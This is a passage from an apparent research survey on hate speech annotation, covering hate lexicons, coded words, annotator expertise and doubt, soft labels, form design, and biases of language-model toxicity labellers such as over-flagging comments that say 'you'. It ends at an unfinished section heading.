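Hate lexicons are lists of slurs and other hostile terms compiled by researchers, companies or volunteers. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) merged nine of them, including HurtLex, Hatebase, Weaponized Word and Wiktionary's lists of derogatory terms. The merged list had 21,263 entries. Many of the original lists give only the word, or the word and a broad category, without separating its hostile sense from its harmless ones.

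After removing plurals, very short words and words without a usable Wiktionary entry, the team had 6,696 words. Of these, 2,503 (37%) had both a derogatory and a neutral sense and fell within the team's limits on word frequency. So for more than a third of the words, an annotator who finds one on a list still has to work out which sense the writer meant.

The team's own lexicon, also called HALTT, gives both kinds of definition for words such as "snowflake", "curry" and "ratchet". These definitions would help an annotator more than a bare list, but the lexicon covers only 19 words because the team built it mainly for testing software. *Explain the Flag* describes a larger-scale approach where a language model reads Wiktionary's definitions and notes the contexts in which each term is offensive.

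Language models may not produce stable lists, however. Franzese and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemini 3 models which of 522 words were offensive in the early twentieth century and which are offensive today, to find the words whose status had changed. The lists from two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20% on average, and those from different models by about 5%. An annotator who asks a chatbot which ordinary words have become insults could get a different answer by asking again.

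Some well-known lexicons are no longer updated. Davidson and colleagues took their search terms from Hatebase, whose owners retired it in 2022. People can still browse it as an archive, and its site directs visitors to other lexicons described there as up to date. HurtLex and three other lists in the merged set come from papers published between 2018 and 2021, and Franzese and colleagues describe them as static. Volunteers still edit Wiktionary, so it is the safer choice for recent words, but they can add a coded word only after someone has noticed it.

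Lists for the same language can also differ greatly. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) used two lists of Burmese hate terms that had only two terms in common. One came from Hatebase and had 72 terms after local experts removed those that were too often harmless. The other had 88 terms, which an organisation in Myanmar had collected while tracking hate speech about COVID-19.

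### Ten words without explanations

When no dictionary explains a coded word, annotators may still be able to infer its meaning from the rest of the post. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, asked people to rate posts containing coded words without explaining the words' hostile meanings. Calderón, Balani and colleagues (2021) report the same experiment in a later journal article, *Linguistic Patterns for Code Word Resilient Hate Speech Identification*.

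The researchers picked eight possible code words: "snakes", "googles", "skypes", "cuckservatives", "creatures", "moslems", "cockroaches" and "primitives". They added the n-word, which everyone should recognise as hateful, and "water", which should look harmless. Participants read five posts for each word and rated each post from 0 (very unlikely to be hate speech) to 4 (very likely).

The team ran the experiment three times with posts from different sources. The first set, of extremist posts, came from two white supremacist websites and from Twitter users connected to their writers. The second came from a general sample of tweets without known hate words, and the third from tweets found by searching for such words. The control posts were the same each time.

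The table includes the two control words. The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' reported accuracy figures, which compare the group's combined ratings with the researchers' own labels.

| Source of posts | Responses | Alpha | Hateful words recognised | Other words rated hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist set | 52 | 0.871 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| General sample | 53 | 0.676 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
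| Search for hate words | 45 | 0.807 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

The participants did well as a group, but the alphas need more caution. The 2017 paper's abstract reports an alpha of 0.676 for the search set, while its main text and the journal article report that figure for the general sample. More importantly, Taylor and colleagues calculated alpha from majority ratings, which hide much of the disagreement between individuals. In the extremist set, the most popular rating for each of the eight code words got only 26% to 41% of the votes. People who nearly agree can choose different ratings on a five-point scale, but these shares still don't fit what an alpha of 0.871 usually means.

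The surrounding text was enough when it showed that the word must refer to people and that the writer was hostile to them. In one post, the writer says that "googles" killed a police officer and set the body on fire, so the word can't mean the search engine. Another writer calls googles worthless and adds the hashtag #backtoafrica, which reveals the target.

Annotators can often recognize the hostility in a post but not its target. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which the writer wants "foreign skypes" deported. The wording shows that skypes are people, but only readers who know the code will understand that the writer means Jews. Recognizing the hostility may be enough for a yes-or-no label, but not if the annotator also has to name the group under attack. A shorter post, such as the invented "Skypes ruined my evening again", could be mistaken for a complaint about video calls.

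The experiment probably makes coded words look easier to recognise than they are. "Moslems" is only an old spelling, and most people know that calling someone a cockroach is an insult. Of the words that readers can't understand without knowing the code, "skypes" had a less decisive result than "googles". Its most common rating was "likely", with 30% of the votes, while 41% rated "googles" "very likely". Participants also knew that they were looking for hate speech, and seven of the ten words in the extremist set were hateful, so anyone who suspected a word in that set would usually have been right.

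Taylor and colleagues also used software to look for coded words by comparing how different communities use the same word. In ordinary tweets, the words used most like "skypes" were names of messaging services, such as WhatsApp and Snapchat. In the extremist set, they included "cockroaches" and "animals". The method produced 55 candidate words with a strong link to known hate words and 262 with a weaker one. Someone would have to check the list first, but annotators could then use it to recognize coded words they would not think to look up.

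### Asking people who know the community

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared two kinds of annotator on 1,851 tweets with images. The tweets came from a network of young people in Chicago, many of them involved with gangs. Two annotators were Black Chicagoans whom a local violence prevention organisation had recommended for their knowledge of the area, its language and its gangs. The other two were graduate students in social work. All four marked tweets for aggression, loss and substance use rather than hate speech, but they faced the same problem of unfamiliar language and signs.

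| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Local expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Local expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The experts and students largely agreed on loss and substance use, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.78 between their combined labels, but the correlation for aggression was only 0.38. In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the experts saw it and the students didn't.

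Interviews showed that the experts could tell a hand sign that showed loyalty to a gang from one that insulted it. They also recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and a drawing of several faces as a tribute to local rappers who had been killed. A slang dictionary wouldn't have helped with any of these, but it might have helped with "asl", which these users wrote for "as hell". The students sometimes misunderstood the word, and they disagreed about substance use in four of the seven tweets containing "asl".

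Local knowledge explains only part of the difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have flagged more tweets because missing a real threat could get someone they knew killed, while the students may have wanted to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The researchers also trained the students in detail but deliberately gave the experts no definitions of the three labels. The experts disagreed with one another about aggression in 13.4% of tweets and admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident.

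On average, the experts finished the whole set within 48 hours of receiving it. The students first learned about the area and its gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and then labelled 100 practice posts for a trainer to review. If a project has a local partner who can find insiders, hiring them may therefore take less time than training outsiders.

Nkemelu and colleagues took a similar approach in Myanmar before the 2020 election. They recruited eight native Burmese speakers who followed the country's politics, and paid them to label Facebook posts. The annotation files linked to each original post, so the annotators could check the context when hate speech was only implied. The study doesn't compare labels made with and without the links, so it can't show how much the links helped.

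For the first four days, the annotators worked in pairs. Each day, both members of a pair labelled the same 100 posts, then discussed their disagreements on a call with a trainer. Average agreement rose from 68.75% in the first round to 93% in the fourth.

Most of that rise came from the annotators choosing "hate speech" less often. They gave that label to an average of 36% of posts in the first round and 5% in the fourth. Pairs labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 59% of posts in the first round and 90% in the fourth. Agreement improved only a little relative to chance. The calls may have taught the annotators to apply a stricter definition without making them much better at picking out the same posts.

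The work produced few examples of hate speech for the effort involved. Although every post contained a term from the combined Burmese lists, the annotators labelled only about 225 of the 5,646 posts (4%) as hate speech. After the paired rounds, they divided up the remaining 4,000 or so posts and labelled them individually, so most posts had only one annotator. The project also needed a local partner, a project manager, a trainer, legal experts to review the guidelines, and a laptop and internet connection for each annotator.

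Even annotators from Myanmar didn't always understand the posts. Nkemelu and colleagues found that sometimes only a few of the eight annotators knew the history behind a hateful remark, and those who did could explain it to their partners during the calls.

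## Letting annotators record doubt

Suppose five annotators read the invented post "Typical. Let one in and the whole lot follow." The form asks whether it is hate speech, yes or no. Three answer yes and two answer no, so the dataset records it as hate speech. If the form had also asked how sure they were, from 1 to 5, and why, the answers might have looked like this:

| Annotator | Answer | Confidence | Reason |
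|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 | It's about migrants, and it insults them |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | Probably migrants, but it could be wasps |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | No idea, so I picked the safer answer |
| 4 | No | 5 | It's about migrants, and it's rude, but it isn't an attack |
| 5 | No | 1 | I can't tell who "the whole lot" are |

Annotators 1 and 4 understand the post the same way but disagree about the definition. The other three are guessing what the post is about, and seeing the parent comment would probably help them. The gold label records none of this, and the vote count would be the same if all five had been certain.

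### An "unclear" option

The simplest way to let annotators record doubt is to give them a third answer. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) recruited ten volunteers with legal training to check posts against eleven definitions of hate speech. The definitions came from Canada's Criminal Code, four Canadian human rights codes and the rules of five social media platforms. The volunteers could answer "violates", "does not violate" or "unclear". The team added "unclear" because some posts contained hateful language or hinted at something that needed more context, but the volunteers couldn't work out what the speaker meant. At least three volunteers judged each post, and the majority answer became its label.

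The experts labelled 22 of the first 488 posts (4.5%) as violations and 28 (5.7%) as unclear. Without the "unclear" option, they would have had to divide those 28 posts between the other two classes. If they had put half in "violates", that class would have grown by nearly two thirds.

The majority vote still hides some doubt, because a post counts as unclear only if "unclear" gets the majority. In the first round, 80 posts had at least one vote for "unclear" or a minority vote for "violates". Luo and colleagues needed more examples of violations, so they asked the experts to rewrite these posts to break a definition. This was sensible, but a classifier can learn little about borderline cases from the rewritten posts.

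Classifiers may also learn not to predict a rare label. One model in the study stopped predicting "unclear" after extra training, but still scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 overall.

In the wasp example, annotators 2, 3 and 5 would probably have chosen "unclear", which would have changed the majority label from hateful to unclear. Researchers learn most from this option when the instructions tie it to a reason, as they did here. With a plain "not sure" button, they can't tell whether the annotator found the rule vague, didn't know a word or was in a hurry.

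### Discussion until the annotators agree

In *Hate speech detection with ADHAR*, Charfi, Besghaier and colleagues (2024) describe labelling 4,240 tweets in several varieties of Arabic, with an option to flag doubtful cases for discussion. The team member who collected a tweet first labelled it "hate" or "not hate". A second member, who couldn't see that label, chose "hate", "not hate" or "discuss". All three annotators then met to review the tweets marked "discuss" and those with conflicting labels. For each tweet, they agreed on a label, moved it to another category, or removed it if everyone found it unclear.

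The finished dataset has only the two original classes, so its users can't tell which tweets needed a meeting. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. But the team aimed to collect tweets that were clearly hateful or clearly not, with a quota of each for every dialect and category, so most should have been easy to label.

Discussion helps when one annotator knows something the others don't, such as what a word means in Tunis. It can also reveal a gap in the rules. But if none of the annotators know what the sender was replying to, discussion can't supply that context, and they may adopt the view of whoever argues hardest.

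A project on a different task shows that the benefit is hard to measure. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators look for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated, in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. During guideline development, three annotators labelled four sets of about 40 tweets and met after each set. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme rose from 0.02 in the first set to 0.45 in the third, then fell to 0.31 in the fourth. The rules also changed during this period, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the meetings. The researchers link the fall to one annotator whose work got worse in streaks, often towards the end of a set.

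Two other people later reviewed the main annotations, choosing the soundest one or writing their own. They agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators had agreed with one another. But the reviewers had already seen the majority's answers, so Pastor and Oostdijk don't treat this agreement as evidence that the majority was right.

### Difficulty ratings

The same project let annotators rate each decision as easy, medium or hard. Counting these as 0, 0.5 and 1 gives an average of 0.45. That could mean that nearly all decisions were medium, or that 45% were hard and the rest easy.

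Annotators also used the buttons inconsistently, rating only 2,808 of about 4,800 annotations. If all the unrated ones were easy, the true average would be about 0.26, and if all were hard, about 0.68. Busy annotators may skip an optional rating even though it takes one click, perhaps most often on the tweets that take the most effort.

A rule in the guidelines hid another kind of doubt. Annotators couldn't see the thread, and they had to label a tweet "none" if this made it ambiguous, for example because they couldn't tell whom a pronoun referred to. That is defensible for a study of arguments contained in a single tweet. In a hate speech project, the same rule would put "They should all be sent back" among the harmless posts, with no record that the missing thread was the reason.

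### Confidence ratings and firm disagreement

Annotators 1 and 4 in the wasp example were both certain, but only a confidence rating shows this. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratings to separate people who firmly disagree from people who are unsure. The ratings come from GAZE4HATE, the eye-tracking experiment in which 43 students rated the hatefulness of German sentences on a seven-point scale and then rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

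For each rating, the researchers calculated how far the student was from everyone else:

Δ(p, i) = | (sum of the other students' ratings of sentence i) / (N − 1) − (student p's rating of sentence i) |

N is the number of students who rated the sentence, and the vertical bars mean that the direction of the difference doesn't matter. Suppose five students rate a sentence 6, 6, 6, 5 and 2. The student who chose 2 has a deviation of 3.75, because the other four ratings average 5.75. The student who chose 5 has a deviation of zero, because the other four ratings average 5.

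Combining confidence with deviation gives four groups:

| Group | Confidence | Deviation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective opinion | High | Low | 1,137 |
| Subjective opinion | High | High | 881 |
| Collective uncertainty | Low | Low | 775 |
| Subjective uncertainty | Low | High | 570 |

Ratings of the same sentence can fall into different groups. "Women are underperformers in our society" mostly drew confident ratings close to the average. "Women have significantly higher pain tolerance" also drew ratings close to the average, but from students who weren't confident in them. Students tended to be unsure about "The Gender-Pay-Gap is not a problem of sexism" and to give it widely differing ratings.

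Annotators' doubt was almost unrelated to how far their ratings were from the average. By these counts, 44% of the confident ratings and 42% of the less confident ones were far from it. A split vote is therefore a poor substitute for asking annotators whether they are sure. They may be just as unsure when they all agree, as with the sentence about pain.

Alaçam and colleagues measured each student's scores against that student's own average, so an occasional 4 for confidence counts as low if the student nearly always chose 5. The group sizes therefore don't show how much doubt there was in absolute terms.

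A low confidence rating also doesn't show why an annotator was unsure. They may have lacked information, found the rule vague or, in this experiment, struggled to choose between neighbouring points on a seven-point scale. A student may have hesitated over the sentence about pain because they didn't know whether it was true. The sentences had no surrounding threads, so the experiment couldn't test whether context would have made anyone more confident. To test that, researchers would have to collect confidence ratings for the same real posts with and without their parent comments.

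#### Effects on classifiers

Alaçam and colleagues also tested how much each group mattered for training. They trained a separate classifier for each student, then repeated the training with one group of ratings given 30% of its normal weight. If the score fell, the classifier had presumably been learning something useful from that group. They used a general German language model and one that earlier researchers had already trained on hate speech, each with and without eye-movement data. The table gives average F1 scores, which measure each model's overall performance, not its performance on each group.

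| Model | All ratings at full weight | Less subjective opinion | Less subjective uncertainty | Less collective uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, text only | 0.574 | 0.544 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Hate speech, text only | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| General, with eye data | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.591 |
| Hate speech, with eye data | 0.694 | 0.683 | 0.637 | 0.701 |

No group was consistently helpful or harmful. Discounting subjective opinion lowered the general text-only model's score in the first test, but raised it to 0.628 when the researchers instead discounted the most extreme ratings most heavily. Each student's test set had only about eight sentences, so small differences may well be due to chance. Still, the results give a reason not to throw away doubtful ratings as noise, since the last model got clearly worse when the researchers discounted them.

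In a separate, more direct comparison of the groups, the general model's predicted probabilities best matched the labels of students who were close to the average. Earlier training on hate speech brought the model closer to the collective opinion but further from the students who deviated from it, whether they were sure or not.

#### What eye movements added

Students' eyes rested on words and jumped back to earlier ones more often when they later reported low confidence. The original analysis found no link between these jumps and hatefulness, but in the new analysis the number of jumps was one of the signs that a student found a sentence hateful. Rereading can therefore accompany doubt, a hateful sentence or both.

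None of the eye measures predicted how far a student's answer would be from the others'. That makes sense, because readers who notice their own confusion still can't tell how 42 other people will answer. Adding eye data raised the general model's score by 0.053 and the hate speech model's by 0.015. Few projects could justify an eye tracker for gains that small, and asking annotators how sure they are is much cheaper.

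### Several questions in place of one

Another approach is to divide the judgment into parts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 annotators labelled 50,070 comments. They answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was respectful, insulting or dehumanising, whether it called for violence, and whether it attacked or defended a group. Nine of the questions had five possible answers. An annotator who can't decide whether a comment is hate speech can still record that it is insulting but not violent.

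A statistical model combines the answers into one score. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), the scores run from strong counter-speech at the negative end to genocidal hate speech at the positive end, and they allow for how severe each annotator is. A simple version of such a model, for a yes-or-no question, is:

log-odds of "yes" = hatefulness of the comment − extremeness of the question − leniency of the annotator

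If the comment scores 1 and the question 0, a strict annotator with a leniency of −1 has log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance of answering yes. A lenient annotator with a leniency of 1 has log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance. The model estimates these values from the pattern of answers. Ada and Ben, who had different thresholds for flagging a post, would count as a strict and a lenient judge of the same comment, and neither would be wrong.

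The method needs ten answers where other methods need one. It also can't correct a misunderstanding that all the annotators share. If they all mistake a joke about wasps for a remark about migrants, the adjusted score will be wrong despite its precision.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tried to find out which questions to ask. They collected 98 definitions of hate speech and interviewed seven researchers, then had ten experts sort the resulting themes into groups. This produced eight facets of judgment:

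- the speaker
- the target
- the content
- the context
- the impact
- the intention
- the language style
- other clues

An annotator with an isolated post can read its content and style but has to guess at much of the rest.

The experts wrote 39 statements about content, target and impact, which are three of the facets. One statement was that the target "has done nothing to provoke this attack", which nobody can judge without seeing the conversation. After testing, Sang and Stanton kept 13 statements that measured five things, including violence, fear of a group and groundless accusation.

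They tested the statements on 170 annotators and found that answers varied with age and personality. They conclude that training people to agree removes meaningful differences between them, but the evidence is too weak to support this. Everyone rated the same two posts, only one of which was hateful, and just 27 people were outside the youngest age group. The two age groups differed in how spread out their answers were. The statements otherwise worked in much the same way for both, so the test doesn't show that older people view hate speech differently.

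### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, so the wasp post would be labeled 60% hateful and 40% not hateful. Soft labels require no extra annotation, because researchers already have the votes and only need to publish them.

A soft label records the share of annotators who called a post hateful, each applying their own threshold. It is easy to mistake for the probability that the post is hateful, and it can miss doubt that a confidence rating would catch. Suppose all five annotators put the probability that a post is hateful at 0.47 and flag only posts above 0.5. All of them answer no, and the soft label is 0% hateful, although everyone was nearly undecided.

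In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested soft labels on HateXplain, where three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these (42.6%), they chose only hate speech or offensive, so all three found the post objectionable but disagreed about how bad it was. Muhumuza and colleagues regard this boundary as the main source of disagreement. But in the other 57%, at least one worker had chosen "normal", so more of the disagreements were about whether the post was objectionable at all.

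They trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels. A third learned to predict individual annotators' answers and then averaged them.

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the workers agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy at the hate/offensive boundary | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
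| Average confidence when wrong at the boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels did not significantly change the classifier's accuracy on borderline posts, but they made it less confident in its mistakes there. The researchers count this as better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and the chance of being right. Some of the drop in confidence comes from the training targets themselves, because a model that learns from targets such as 67% tends to give less extreme answers. Lower confidence in mistakes is still useful to a platform that sends doubtful posts to a human moderator.

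The low accuracy says less about the classifiers than it appears to. Every post at the boundary had a vote of two to one. Suppose a share p of all possible workers would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. Given that three workers split two to one, the chance that the majority chose hate speech is:

3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

If p is 60%, even a classifier that estimated p exactly and always predicted "hate speech" would match the gold label only 60% of the time. So accuracy against the majority vote of three annotators is a poor test of a method meant to preserve disagreement among annotators.

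Muhumuza and colleagues also compared the words that workers highlighted. In 73% of the pairs of workers who chose different labels at the boundary, the highlights overlapped substantially. They take this as a sign that the workers had different thresholds, not that they misread the posts. That is plausible, though some workers in HateXplain highlighted words to justify a label that others had chosen. Two people can also highlight the same slur while imagining different speakers.

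In the enthymeme project, soft labels appeared to help more. On the test set, the share of enthymemes that the classifier found rose from 61% to 71%, but that was only five more tweets out of 51. On the larger development set, the share fell from 67% to 65%. The two classifiers also used different training objectives. The gains in accuracy are uncertain, so for now soft labels are worth keeping mainly because they record how the annotators' votes split.

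### The layout of the form

Adding a button changes the form, and the form can affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* measured this effect by randomly assigning 917 annotators to five layouts. All five groups labeled the same 3,000 tweets from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues and received the same definitions and examples. Three annotators labeled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
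|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators gave both labels least often when the two appeared on one screen. This layout is probably the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could have ticked both. Seeing the labels side by side may also have made them think harder about the difference. The hate speech button came first in the list, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order.

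Majority labels for hate speech agreed only moderately between layouts, with alphas from 0.48 to 0.60. No two groups used the same layout, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement was due to the layout. Classifiers trained on labels from one layout did no better on test labels from that layout than on those from other layouts.

None of the layouts was clearly best, and the researchers suggest using a mixture. The same caution applies to forms that record doubt. If one project offers an "unclear" option and another doesn't, that may be why their rates of hate speech differ.

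### A conversation before labelling

The methods so far record doubts that annotators already have. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tried to change what annotators bring to the task. Their procedure, AXLE, starts with a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. A chatbot then asks the annotator about their connection to the issue, usually for five turns, and writes a first-person account from the answers. The annotator can reread it while labelling.

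The experiment had 104 annotators, of whom 60 went through AXLE first and 44 went straight to labelling. Each rated ten posts for harm from 1 to 5 and gave written reasons. The researchers created 30 deliberately ambiguous posts on immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. The posts contained no slurs, could pass as ordinary opinion, and were likely to mean something different to people with experience of the group concerned.

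| Measure | Without AXLE | With AXLE |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Average entropy of the ratings for a post | 1.88 bits | 2.05 bits |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |

Thinking about their own lives may have helped annotators notice harm they would otherwise have missed. The reasons they gave fit this explanation. In a sample of 240 reasons, the share that drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with similar rhetoric rose from 21% to 51%, while the share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%.

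The higher ratings could also be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. After a long conversation about a divisive issue, an annotator might easily conclude that they are expected to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that such pressure should have made people agree more, but they agreed less. However, pressure that affects some people more than others would also spread the ratings out. For posts about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in spread, which fits either explanation. For posts about gender, the average hardly moved but the ratings spread out, which a simple push towards "harmful" wouldn't cause.

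Both alphas are close to zero, as expected for posts written to divide people, so the fall from 0.111 to 0.066 is weak evidence by itself. The conversation also lengthened the median session from 44 to 51 minutes, and some annotators talked about painful experiences of discrimination.

Without AXLE, annotators withheld judgment because context was missing in about 19% of the sampled written reasons. With AXLE, they did so in about 13%, although nobody had received any more information about the posts. Some annotators may have relied on their own experience in place of the missing context. Experience can give them real knowledge of how hostile communities use a phrase, but it can't show what a particular sender was replying to.

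### One enforceable label or the spread of views

The main argument for a single label is that a platform has to either leave a post up or take it down. Luo and colleagues want labels to follow enforceable rules, because otherwise a classifier's output may have little to do with the law. They took 20 posts from a dataset of implicit hate speech, nine of which were originally labelled hateful. The legal experts found that none broke any of the eleven definitions. One post complained about lending money to people who could face deportation, which the researchers call discrimination but not hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues likewise turned a platform's policy into fixed categories to measure how well the platform enforced its own rules.

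Munir and colleagues belong to the perspectivist movement, which treats different labels as legitimate readings by people in different social positions. If a project rejects annotators who often disagree with the majority, it may lose those who recognise insults that the others miss. Muhumuza and colleagues want researchers to replace the hate/offensive choice with a scale, have people review disputed posts, and recruit more annotators from the groups under attack. They also call for fair pay, informed consent and mental health support for these annotators, because the work exposes them to abuse of their own community.

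The two sides are partly answering different questions, as with prescriptive and descriptive instructions. A project can also serve both by storing every vote and applying a rule at the end to produce a single label. The votes can't be recovered from a majority label alone, so the case for keeping the spread of votes is stronger, even for platforms that need a yes-or-no label.

But annotators sometimes vote differently because they lack context, not because they hold different views. Three of the five people who read the wasp post wanted to know what "one" referred to, and had no disagreement with anyone about hate speech. Treating their votes as perspectives would mean recording guesses as opinions. Luo and colleagues compare their majority vote to a court's decision, but a court can hear evidence about who said something, to whom and in reply to what. Their experts had to choose "unclear"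 when they needed that evidence.

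## Classifiers and language models that judge posts alone

The legal experts could answer "unclear" when a post lacked context, but most classifiers have to score every post. A classifier that reads one post at a time has no more information about the conversation than the annotators who labelled its training data, and some of the labels it learns from are guesses.

### How guesses get into a classifier

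During training, a program gives each of thousands of labelled posts a score between 0 and 1. After each post, it adjusts its internal numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the gold label (1 for hateful, 0 for not). When very similar posts have different labels, the usual training methods push the score towards the share of those posts that annotators labelled hateful.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 posts much like "They should all be sent back", and annotators label 70 of them hateful because they assume most are about migrants. A classifier trained on these labels will learn to score such posts at about 0.7. It will give the same score on a phone company's support forum, where almost every such post is advice to customers about returning products.

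Random labelling mistakes do less harm. If annotators also flipped one label in ten at random, the share would fall from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66, and the classifier would still flag these posts. Collecting more labels doesn't correct a misreading that annotators share. If nearly all of them take a reclaimed slur for an insult, more labels only make the classifier more confident in the mistake. Researchers usually test the classifier on posts labelled in the same way, so the test counts the mistake as a correct answer.

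A language model that receives a post and a written policy doesn't need a labelled dataset, but it has about as much context as a crowd worker with a tweet and a page of instructions. Its answer depends on which context it treats as likely and where it sets the cut-off. Crowd workers' assumptions and cut-offs vary, and the differences partly cancel out in a vote, whereas a platform that uses one model applies the same ones to every post.

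The system in *Explain the Flag* judges tweets from their text alone. Its developers acknowledge that information about the sender can matter when people use slurs about themselves. They argue that platforms often lack this information, and that tone, target and wording are often enough to judge a post. That is probably true of most posts, but wording isn't enough to settle borderline ones.

### The end of Perspective

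For years the standard tool for scoring toxicity was Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit that other programs can call. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 research papers about it or using it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detection systems, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

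The service ends on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw isn't helping users move to a replacement, and many are turning to language models. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend that users of its Perspective plugin switch to one that checks posts with a language model.

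### "You" as a sign of toxicity

Changing the tool can change what researchers conclude. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026), Yue and Vance compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The raters had seen each comment without its parent, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question as the raters, using the same definitions.

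The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the raters considered non-toxic. "You" includes related words such as "your". Detoxify is an older classifier that stands in for Perspective.

| Labeller | Flagged, no "you" | Flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

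Haiku flags "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". The two Claude models flag far more comments than the raters do. When Yue and Vance made them and five open models flag comments at the same overall rate as the raters, the models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

This matters for research on conversations because people say "you" more often deep in a thread. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain such a word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. With each level of reply, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points in the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's labels. A researcher relying on Haiku would conclude that discussions become more toxic as they go on. Detoxify shows almost no trend.

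Comments with "you" might differ in other ways, such as containing more disagreement. To test the effect of the word itself, Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns, replacing "you" with "they" or "them" and "your" with "their". They changed 24,116 comments in a sample of 60,668 and had the models label them again. The false rise (the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters') shrank by 67%, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies at least two levels down raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

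Some of this difference may be reasonable, since an insult to someone's face can be worse than one about an absent person. After the change, Haiku stopped flagging the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child," which no rater had called toxic, though many readers would. Still, the raters' trend would be wrong only if they missed more rudeness in deep replies than in shallow ones. Other raters who saw the parent comments also found no rise with depth.

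Showing Haiku the parent comment increased its false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the parent shows whom "you" refers to. Sonnet's false rise hardly changed. With the parent visible, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise among the affected replies, so Haiku was also responding to something else in these exchanges, perhaps the general look of an argument. Human raters of the same news comments, by contrast, tended to find them less toxic when they saw the parent.

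Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false rise 0.26 points larger, and letting it reason for longer added 0.83 points.

A routine accuracy check could easily miss such a bias. Yue and Vance give an invented case where 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level. The share it flags at depth d is then:

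0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.01d) = 0.125 + 0.009d

The model's labels therefore show a rise of 0.9 points per level where there is none. Their Cohen's kappa with the human labels is 0.58, which many hate speech projects would accept.

The bias is smaller when the question is about hate speech rather than toxicity. Haiku flagged non-hateful comments as hate speech more often if they contained "you", by 2.9 percentage points in conversations from Reddit and 5.9 points in those from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The gap for toxicity in the news comments was 16.9 points. Hate speech definitions require a protected group, so the pronoun probably matters less.

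### Eight systems and three reclaimed slurs

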